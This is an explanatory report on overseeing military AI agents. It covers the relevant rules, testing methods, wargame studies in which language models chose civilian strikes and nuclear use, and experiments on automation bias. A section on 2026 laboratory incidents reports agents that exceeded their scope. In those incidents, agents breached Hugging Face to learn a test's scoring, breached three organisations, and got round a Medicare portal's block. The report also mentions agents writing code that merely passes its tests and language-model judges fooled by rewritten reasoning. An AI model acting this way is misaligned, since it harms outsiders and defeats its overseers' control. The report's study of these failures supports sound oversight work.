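UN talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons. Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and urged a ban on them, NDTV notes. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations. A group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is doing the main drafting and was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

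The group must draft elements of a possible instrument by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its drafts describe weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention. A treaty based on them could restrict connecting an agent that ranks targets directly to a launcher, but it would not restrict the agent if an officer decided whether to fire.

### Which rules cover agents that only advise

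| Instrument | Whom it binds | Human act it requires | Covers agents that only advise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | All parts of the US Department of Defense | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment"; senior officials approve certain autonomous weapons twice | No |
| AI Ethical Principles (2020) | US defence personnel | Use judgement and care; remain responsible | Yes, in general terms |
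| Hegseth's direction on GenAI.mil (2025) | Users of the platform | Verify all outputs before use | Yes, on that platform |
| Joint targeting doctrine (April 2026) | US commanders and targeting staff | Avoid over-reliance on AI; commanders answer for effects and legality | Yes, in targeting |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Heads of US national security agencies | Ensure that people can monitor and correct AI; protect civil liberties | Yes, in general terms |
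| Accelerated Mission Software (September 2026) | US defence organisations and their developers | Review AI-generated code; approve critical changes | Only when they produce code |
| Anthropic's contract limits | Nobody at the Pentagon, which refused them | Make the final decision to use force | Disputed |
| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | Nobody unless enacted | Supervise, intervene, keep records of target selection | Unclear |
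| UK policy and JSP 936 | British defence organisations | Be suitably involved in weapons' attacks; assess and own AI risks | Yes |
| NATO principles (2021) | NATO members, politically | Take clear responsibility; be able to switch systems off | Yes, in general terms |
| Law of armed conflict | States and their forces, including attack planners | Verify targets, weigh civilian harm, cancel unlawful attacks | Yes, when advice feeds an attack |
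| UN drafts on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Keep human control over weapons | No |

In the strait, an American commander who approves a strike from the agent's three options is a human in the loop, but must still be able to show that the staff did what was feasible to verify the target. A headquarters could add an approval gate that holds every strike order until a named analyst has recorded the source and age of the reports behind it and looked for evidence against the agent's assessment. Under the published American rules, the commander decides whether to add this gate.

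## Tests of how reliably agents perform and stay within their instructions

When the Department of Defense announced its Agent Network in June 2026, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". That promise is harder to keep for agents than for most earlier military AI. A classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, is fairly simple to test. An engineer collects a few thousand photographs of ships that experts have labelled as military or civilian, runs the program on them and counts the mistakes. If the photographs resemble the ones the program will process at sea, the error rate is a good guide to how well it will perform there.

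The agent that advises the commander on the strait takes dozens of steps before it produces anything a tester could assess. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) calls this sequence a trajectory. Testers have to examine all of it, because the final plan may look sensible even if the agent queried the wrong database along the way.

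Conditions also change between the test and the operation. The agent chooses which sources to query, so testers cannot fix its inputs in advance. If it keeps notes from one watch to the next, it may treat an earlier guess as fact. It may then behave differently from how it did when testers approved it, even though nobody has changed its software.

A plan also has no single correct answer to test against. Two staffs could give the same agent the same problem and receive different plans that are both good. Outputs that look similar can also differ greatly in risk. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit, and the other is protecting the main force and would leave an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who classes both moves as "unit reassignment" and checks only one may miss the dangerous proposal.

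### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes *n* steps without error with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step would therefore complete about 61 per cent of 50-step tasks without error (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
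| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Richard and colleagues point out that real steps are not independent, because each step's output becomes the next step's input. Errors may therefore cluster. For example, an agent doing 50-step tasks might misread the goal in one task out of ten, get 10 per cent of the steps wrong in those tasks and make no errors in the rest. Its average error rate is still 1 per cent per step, but about 90 per cent of its tasks contain no error. The other tasks contain five errors each on average and are probably useless. Confirming the goal at the start would help this agent a lot, but would do little for one whose errors are scattered.

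If a check after every step finds and corrects four errors in five, the agent completes about 90 per cent of 50-step tasks correctly instead of 61 per cent. The lower figure is better read as a warning about long tasks than as a prediction for a particular agent. It also doesn't reflect how serious an error is, so a misspelt name counts as much as a misidentified ship.

Showing that an agent is highly reliable takes many trials. If it fails none of *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. They therefore need about 300 runs without a failure to be that confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. That is feasible for a weekly report but slow for campaign plans that officers spend hours grading. If the agent keeps its memory between runs, the runs do not all test the same agent.

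### What testers could measure in command and control

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. The practices cover testing separate components, testing the integrated system, and monitoring it after deployment. They depend on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. One is that repeated trials measure a single stable system.

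A case for trusting a system needs a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Richard and colleagues find that agents mainly weaken the argument. For example, an agent may have planned well in 300 runs last spring, but that is a weak reason to trust it this autumn if it now uses new databases and has six months of notes in its memory. The researchers propose replacing broad claims about a system with ten narrower ones.

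| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works within a stated role and setting | Scenarios sampled from a declared range of missions | An enemy will look for conditions outside that range |
| Testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps behind a good-looking answer | Step-by-step review of tool choices and their order | Slow and costly |
| Software blocks forbidden high-stakes actions | Formal rules that apply before each tool call | Broad mission goals are hard to turn into exact rules |
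| Testers can tell a real change from ordinary variation | Repeated runs from the same starting state | A good average can hide bad cases |
| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Replays of recorded runs; changes to one memory at a time | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Corrections reach every copy of a wrong fact in time | Tests of deletion and rollback | Harm may spread before the last copy changes |
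| Results for components hold for the whole assembly | Tests of the assembly in several arrangements | The number of combinations grows rapidly |
| Testers can examine the messages between agents | Deliberate distortion of those messages | Ordinary language has no fixed specification |
| Testers can trace a failure to its origin | Insertion of known faults | Well-formed but false content passes simple checks |
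| Testers can detect behaviour that appears only in a group of agents | Monitoring of coordination and tool use | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

A system's components need to be tested together as well as separately. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, attackers obtained unsafe output from two models less than 3 per cent of the time when they attacked each model alone, but 43 per cent of the time when they used the two together. A headquarters that adds a new agent to an approved team therefore needs to test the whole team again.

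Using another language model as a judge would make step-by-step review cheaper, but such judges are easy to mislead. In one study, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions, which raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues recommend using these judges to explore and sort results, but not to certify a system.

Some evidence can only come from use. A headquarters could keep a frozen copy of the agent it tested, regularly give the copy a sample of live inputs, and compare its output with that of the agent in use. A growing difference would be a reason to retest. Test results would also have an expiry date, and a named person would be responsible for any risk the tests had not covered.

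Richard and colleagues leave several problems open. Nobody has established how much an agent's behaviour must change before it needs to be retested or withdrawn. It is unclear how much of a commander's judgement engineers can turn into enforceable rules, or how to test a team of agents that reorganises itself during an operation. The largest gap is the lack of agreed criteria for how much time and awareness an officer needs to control an agent. Richard and colleagues also tested no agents themselves. They inferred the weaknesses from public documents, and many of the proposed remedies come from preprints and are untried in command and control. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems.

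Narrow claims are still useful because a commander can compare them with the task at hand. However, a new model would require retesting most of the ten claims, and the department's 30-day target for fielding new models leaves little time to run each important task hundreds of times.

### Strikes on civilian targets in simulated wars

Researchers can partly get around the lack of an answer key by counting clearly bad choices. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) did this with air strikes in an October 2025 benchmark of three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. One model controlled all six unnamed nations in each simulated crisis. Each nation could take up to three actions per turn for 14 turns, from a list of 30 ranging from diplomacy to bombing.

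Each model played ten runs in each of three settings (the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East), for a total of 90 runs across all models. Only the region changed between settings, so different choices would be evidence of regional bias.

The list included five strikes each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall measured legal risk by counting civilian strikes, which breach the principle of distinction, and dual-use strikes, which may be lawful. To measure moral harm, he gave each of these ten strikes a casualty score based on three historical attacks of the same kind. A strike on a bridge scored 5, and one on a residential city scored 221.

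| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Average casualty score, turns 1–4 | Average casualty score, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

All three models chose civilian targets in some runs, and the average harm of their dual-use and civilian strikes rose as the crisis continued. This rise matters for planning agents, which staff would use over many turns, and a single-question test would miss it. Only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 showed a statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes.

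The six nations could take 252 actions per run. Choosing at random from the list would have produced about 42 civilian strikes, so the models avoided them most of the time. A headquarters would still find even Gemini-2.5's rate alarming, because a single recommendation to bomb a hospital is serious even if all the others are harmless.

The evidence of regional bias is weaker. Region made no significant difference to civilian strikes. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini-2.5 chose 82 per cent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East and 56 per cent more in Eastern Europe, while LLaMA-3.1 chose 48 per cent more in Eastern Europe. With only ten runs per model in each region, the study could easily have missed a moderate bias.

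Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have chosen attacks more often because half the actions on the list were attacks. He also had no human players for comparison. The three models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how the models the Pentagon uses in 2026 would behave, but the method would work on newer ones.

### Escalation in simulated crises

Drinkall adapted his simulation from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who used language models to control invented nations and measured how far each crisis escalated. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis scenario between the United States and China, and the models were more aggressive than the experts.

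Newer models have not removed the concern. In February 2026, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Both sides chose their actions at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intended actions, which could differ from the ones they took.

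At least one side made nuclear threats or similar signals in every game. Each model played only 14 sides. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 cases (86 per cent), Gemini in 11 (79 per cent) and GPT-5.2 in 9 (64 per cent). Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation randomly replaced its choices with more extreme ones to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

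Deadlines appeared to have a strong effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. The effect of deadlines is still worth testing in an AI adviser, because staff in a crisis will often tell it how little time they have.

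*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test on a much larger scale. In August 2026, the researchers published about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. Half of the scenarios were about escalation, and the rest covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers asked every question five times, shuffling the options each time.

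In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nuclear use alone stayed below 2 per cent. On average, the models chose one of the two in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may partly reflect the two countries' real policies, so Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

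The inconsistency of the answers may matter more to a commander than the averages, because a commander who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

GPT-5.2 was included in both tests, but used nuclear weapons far more often in Payne's games. Part of the difference comes from the number of decisions, as Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. In the benchmark, the highest rate of nuclear use among the eight models was 1.9 per cent of decisions. If each decision were independent, a model with that rate would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 26 per cent of 16-turn games. GPT-5.2 did so in 64 per cent of Payne's games. The rest of the difference probably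 comes from the design of the game, including its opponents, deadlines and the fact that one side wins.

### What a simulation can show about a deployed adviser

A simulated crisis can show that a model is capable of a certain failure, and researchers can repeat the simulation to see what makes the failure more or less common. They can also use it to compare models fairly, under the same conditions. If one candidate for a planning tool recommends strikes on hospitals four times as often as another, a buyer should ask why.

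Tests of other systems cannot establish how often a headquarters' own AI adviser would fail, because a deployed system has its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing that complete system separately. The models in Drinkall's and Payne's simulations also ran whole countries, while an adviser makes suggestions that a commander may reject. Measuring how often commanders would spot bad advice requires experiments with people.

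It is also hard to judge whether a model is unusually aggressive without comparing it with humans. Drinkall cites Emery's hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted wargames produce more escalation because they hide the harm each move does to people. If so, some of the models' aggression may come from the format. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison of models with human experts is valuable for this reason, but it used older models and a single crisis.

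Good behaviour in a simulation is only modest reassurance, because a real opponent may feed the AI adviser false reports that no scenario included. A more realistic test would give the actual adviser to some staffs and not others, as in the trial proposed for the DASH 3 claim. It would also vary the deadline and the wording, and repeat each crisis several times.

### Laboratory agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

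These simulations do not test whether an agent stays within its authorised scope, because the models can only choose actions from a list. Agents with real tools can find actions that nobody listed. This happened in several laboratories in 2026 and harmed outsiders.

In the largest known case, OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber skills when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

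An investigation published on 26 August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked. This was still connected to their task, but they went far beyond the permitted means to pursue it.

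On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cyber evaluations it had misconfigured. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations dated back to April. The public learned about the earliest activity three to four months after it happened.

An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. OpenAI was training a model to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. When the portal blocked its request for information, the agent found a way around the restriction. Officials said the portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent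 had reached patients' records. The agent also used three other government websites, which officials said it was authorised to access.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach happened on 18 June. OpenAI says it discovered the breach about eight weeks later, in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and tests after the Hugging Face attack. The government's systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation will examine why.

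OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, describes what happened next. The notice went to a public inbox, where staff read it the next day. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security authority, on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details a week later. The Albanese government made the case public on 24 September. Even after OpenAI had found the problem, the information took weeks to reach people who could investigate it.

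These cases are good evidence that agents can exceed their scope in ordinary research as well as in cyber tests, and that developers can take weeks to notice. None of the cases involved an armed force. They also do not show how often agents exceed their scope, because nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which agents stayed within it.

### The case for restricted networks

Supporters of military agents can reply that defence systems differ because their agents run on restricted networks, can use fewer tools, and work for users with defined permissions. This is a strong reply to the Medicare case, since an agent with no route to the public internet cannot break into a foreign website. GenAI.mil's rule that an agent inherits its user's access to the central data platform also limits the damage the agent can do.

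The Hugging Face attack is harder to dismiss because OpenAI had intended to isolate those agents too. Anthropic's evaluations also ran with settings that differed from the intended ones. Both cases suggest that a written limit is weak protection until someone has tested whether the software enforces it. Even on a closed network, an agent can cause harm by wrongly opening a personnel file or changing a supply order.

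The reply also applies more clearly to agents in classified clouds than to those on unclassified networks. Drinkall documents that commercial models have run in clouds for classified work since 2024, but staff had built 103,000 agents on unclassified networks by April 2026. The department would have to specify which outside services those agents can reach.

Testers could check whether agents stay within their instructions by building a replica of a defence network and giving the agents tasks that are easier to complete by breaking a rule. They would place forbidden files and tools where the agents appear able to reach them, then count how often the agents try to use them and how often they succeed. Blocked attempts matter because a later configuration error could allow them to succeed. The testers should also compare each agent's documented permissions with what it can actually do, and repeat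 the test after every change of model or tools.

GenAI.mil is used so heavily that a small test could miss a breach rate that matters. Three hundred sessions without a breach would rule out a breach rate above 1 per cent, but at April's volume of 180,000 sessions a week, 1 per cent would mean 1,800 breaches a week. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 sessions without a breach. The platform ran that many sessions in less than two weeks, so the department could estimate the rate from its own logs if they record every tool call and refusal. It could publish the totals without revealing what the agents were working on.

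Logs only help if someone reads them in time, so the department could run unannounced drills in which a test agent is made to act outside its scope, and measure how long staff take to notice and stop it. If they took only minutes, that would be good evidence that defence networks are safer than the laboratories, where OpenAI needed nine days in one case and about eight weeks in another.

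## Experiments on people who check AI recommendations

Rules that rely on human judgement assume that an officer would usually notice a wrong recommendation, even one that looks like all the others. This is harder to know than how quickly staff notice an agent that leaves its authorised scope, which drills can show. For more than twenty years, researchers have tested whether people notice wrong recommendations, mostly with students and civilians, and mostly with single recommendations rather than the long sequences of actions that agents carry out.

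Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person accepts a wrong recommendation, such as a strike on a fishing boat that the agent mislabelled as a patrol boat. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, such as a patrol boat that the agent left off its list. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

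Both too much and too little trust in automated systems have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents that killed three people in 2003, after the automated identification system of Patriot missile batteries failed and crews followed a practice of defaulting to automatic settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

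### Accepting a wrong recommendation

In the early 2000s, the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether software should recommend which missile to send to a new target. They gave 64 undergraduates about 90 minutes of training and a qualifying quiz. Each student then solved two problems on paper using a table of available missiles. For one problem, the table also had symbols ranking the three best choices. Half the students received a wrong ranking because the software could not account for a piece of intelligence that the students had been given.

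The ranking made decisions significantly faster (partial eta squared = 0.374), accounting for about 37 per cent of the variation in decision time that the other factors in the analysis did not explain. It did not make answers significantly more accurate overall, and students made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong (*p* = 0.024). They took no longer over wrong rankings than over right ones, which suggests that many did not notice a conflict. However, the students with a wrong ranking also had an extra fact to consider, so their problem may have been harder.

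Cummings and Guerlain left the ranking out of their next prototype. The software would list the missiles that could reach the target, and the operator would choose one. A headquarters could similarly have its planning agent list the ships that can reach the strait in time without recommending any.

Horowitz and Kahn's study was much larger, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received an opinion from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it disagreed with the participant's first answer only about half the time. If few people changed an answer that the adviser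 had confirmed, participants switched in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on simulated drone strikes in which civilians deferred to the AI even more often. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or allied civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

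| Experiment | Participants | Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | Correct first answers | Correct final answers when the robot disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the laboratory | 135 | 58.3% | 72.1% | 53.8% |
| Online | 423 | 67.3% | 65.0% | 41.3% |

A robot that displayed its opinion only in a text box persuaded people in 65.1 per cent of disagreements, almost as often as one with a face and gestures. This matters for defence agents, which usually communicate in text.

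Participants in these experiments could not check the robot's opinion because the symbol was gone. On average, they rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100. The results therefore show how readily unsure people defer to a machine rather than how carefully they check it. An analyst who can open the original reports should do better, but an officer with a few seconds and no access to them is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

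### Cadets and other military samples

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under who had been surveyed in 2022 for the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for civilians.

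Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 12) and civilians about 18 per cent (15 to 21). These figures are adjusted for differences such as age, AI background and practice scores.

The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that military training explains the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The cadets also took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. Statistical adjustment reduces these problems but cannot rule them out.

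Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably too high. They say that the AI contradicted the participant in these trials, but the 516 cadet trials nearly match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

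*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical military decisions, found more scepticism. Participants who had a robot adviser often doubted its moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. One called it "useful for intel" but did not trust its advice. People may be more willing to rely on a machine to identify a boat than to decide whether it is right to sink it. However, these findings come from participants' explanations of their own choices, which are weaker evidence than their responses to a recommendation that the researchers know is wrong.

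These aircraft experiments tested no working officers, and the most similar participants were cadets. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing non-commissioned officers, officers from other services and people later in their careers. None of the experiments above reproduces a full shift, and vigilance may be much lower in the seventh hour of a shift than in a twelve-minute survey.

### Missing what the agent left out

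There is less evidence on errors of omission. The aircraft task could not measure them, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. Richard and colleagues draw on older research in which people monitored automated equipment. More automation usually improved routine performance, but people recovered less well when the automation failed. They noticed failures later and needed time to work out what was happening before they could act.

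In a test closer to a headquarters' work, researchers would give several staffs the same hundred reports and an agent's summary of them. For half the staffs, the summary would leave out a report that two patrol boats had left port. The researchers would count how many of those staffs noticed the omission, and measure how long the other staffs spent searching for omissions in a complete summary.

### Supervising a long sequence of actions

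A person who supervises an agent has to judge both its recommendation and the steps behind it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise software agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, monitored it as it ran, and reviewed the result. For the officer with the weekly report, this would mean choosing which folders the agent can open, agreeing on the dates, watching the search and reading the draft.

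The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Because agent-written code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This is risky because agents sometimes write code that passes its tests but does not work properly, as other researchers have found. A planner would take the same risk by checking an agent's distances and fuel and then assuming that the rest of the plan was sound.

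Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and all of them used agents at least weekly. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more difficulty. Interviews cannot show how many errors the developers missed. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, in which 13 worried about subtle bugs passing review and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code. Losing that understanding could make supervision harder over time, because people are less able to spot errors in work they no longer understand.

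Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 400 web tasks containing more than 4,200 human and agent actions. Some users left the agent alone, some watched it closely, some shared the work and some took over completely. The researchers trained models to predict when a user would step in, and users rated agents with these models 36.8 per cent more useful. But a model that learns when people intervene also learns not to prompt them at points where they usually miss errors.

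Nobody can approve every action in a long sequence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 respondents also preferred check-ins at key milestones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks for approval after an irreversible action is only notifying the person.

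The Singapore document also proposes relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable, which would give people more time to review riskier actions. However, Richard and colleagues note that people pay less attention to systems that are usually right, so they could review the remaining requests less carefully as the agent gains more freedom.

### How many errors pass in a shift

The following example uses invented figures. An officer reviews 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each one without breaks. If 5 per cent are wrong, the shift contains ten errors. An officer who catches 60 per cent of them stops six, and four pass. For *N* recommendations, an error rate *e* and a catch rate *c*, the number that pass is

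*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

If the officer rejects no correct recommendations, the approval rate is 97 per cent (194 of 200). An officer who approved everything unread would have a rate of 100 per cent, so the two would look almost the same in a monthly report. Richard and colleagues advise recording how often people reject recommendations, and why. To judge whether a 3 per cent rejection rate was good, a reviewer would also need to know how many recommendations were wrong.

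Richard and colleagues warn that how much each officer has to review may depend on the agent's output rather than the number of staff. If the agent in the example doubled its output to 400 recommendations, the officer would have 1.2 minutes for each one. Eight errors would get through if the officer still caught the same share of them. If the shorter time reduced that share to 40 per cent, 12 would get through.

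Checking fewer recommendations more carefully helps only if the officer can tell which ones are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a thorough check takes six minutes and catches 90 per cent of errors. The officer can check 80 recommendations and must approve the rest unread. If the 80 are a random sample, they contain four errors on average and the officer catches an average of 3.6, fewer than with quick checks of everything. If the officer uses a good measure of risk to choose the 80 and they include eight of the ten errors, the officer catches an average of 7.2.

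### Training and explanations

Kahn and colleagues' study is the best evidence here for training, because West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and decision-making. However, the cadets were not randomly assigned to receive that teaching.

A short course could even increase overreliance on AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, the estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A brief introduction might therefore move a cautious beginner into the middle group. However, the study compared different people and did not test training, and some of the switches were to correct answers.

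Training also cannot make up for a confusing interface. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. The report still recommends standards for what users must understand before they operate a system. Two eight-hour days of training a year, spread over 200 shifts, come to less than five minutes a shift, so training adds little time per recommendation.

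Explanations have had more mixed results. Richard and colleagues report that showing people more of how a system works often improves their awareness and accuracy. But explanations can also lead people to rely on the system too much, especially if they are hard to follow or merely make the answer sound more plausible. A fluent paragraph about why a boat is hostile may persuade an officer without giving them a way to check it. A link to the radar track and the time of the last sighting would be more useful.

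If each explanation takes 30 seconds to read, 200 of them take 100 minutes, which leaves the officer 1.9 minutes per recommendation for everything else. The explanations are worthwhile only if they shorten the checks or help the officer catch more errors.

### Confidence scores and forced delay

Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. The description made little difference among the comparable civilians. In Horowitz and Kahn's full sample, describing an AI adviser as well tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points.

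Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible given what the cadets knew, but it could not have made them more accurate, because advice under both descriptions was right or wrong at random. People could likewise respond sensibly to an agent's stated confidence without becoming more accurate if the agent expresses high confidence in bad recommendations. The descriptions also applied to the adviser as a whole, so the result is only indirect evidence about how people respond to scores for individual recommendations. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Kim and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to over-rely on AI when its answers expressed uncertainty in words.

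Scores take almost no time to read and can help the officer decide which recommendations to check longest. Suppose they mark 20 of the 200 recommendations as doubtful, and these contain six of the ten errors. The officer spends ten minutes on each doubtful recommendation and about a minute and a half on each of the others. If the officer catches 90 per cent of the errors in the doubtful group and 50 per cent of the rest, 2.6 errors pass on average, compared with four without scores. If the doubtful group contains only one error, 4.6 pass, which is worse than without scores. A headquarters should therefore compare an agent's scores with its error rate before using them to allocate time.

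A forced delay makes people think before they see or accept the recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance when people planned healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving people time to deliberate before the recommendation appears, or showing it only when the person asks.

Their own experiments are a reason for caution, because most reversals still followed the robot's random advice even though participants, like people in the aircraft studies, had committed to an answer before the robot disagreed. Thinking first probably helps most if the person uses the time to examine evidence. A countdown before the approval button works would not help an officer who does nothing while waiting.

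Spending one minute on independent judgement before each recommendation would take 200 minutes, or 42 per cent of the shift. Doing so only for the 20 most serious decisions would take 20 minutes.

### Second reviewers and planted errors

A second reviewer could in theory catch much of what the officer misses. If the reviewer independently catches 60 per cent of the four remaining errors, 1.6 get through on average. Reviewing all 200 recommendations again takes another 480 minutes, or 200 minutes for each additional error caught.

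The two people's checks are unlikely to be fully independent, because both people see the same recommendation and the errors that the officer misses are probably the most convincing ones. If the reviewer catches only a quarter of those remaining errors, he or she will stop one error in the extra shift.

Replacing an AI-assisted reviewer with someone working alone may not remove the AI's influence if that person has used it before. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a report of three experiments, found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. They also carried the bias over to ambiguous cases. A more independent reviewer would have little experience with the agent and would assess the original reports before seeing its recommendation. If each assessment took ten minutes, covering the 20 most serious cases would add 200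 minutes of staff time.

Planted errors are deliberate mistakes that a headquarters inserts to keep people alert and to measure how many they catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This suggests that occasional planted errors could keep officers more careful. The evidence is indirect, because accuracy in those studies varied for other reasons. Officers who expect planted errors may also reject more good recommendations.

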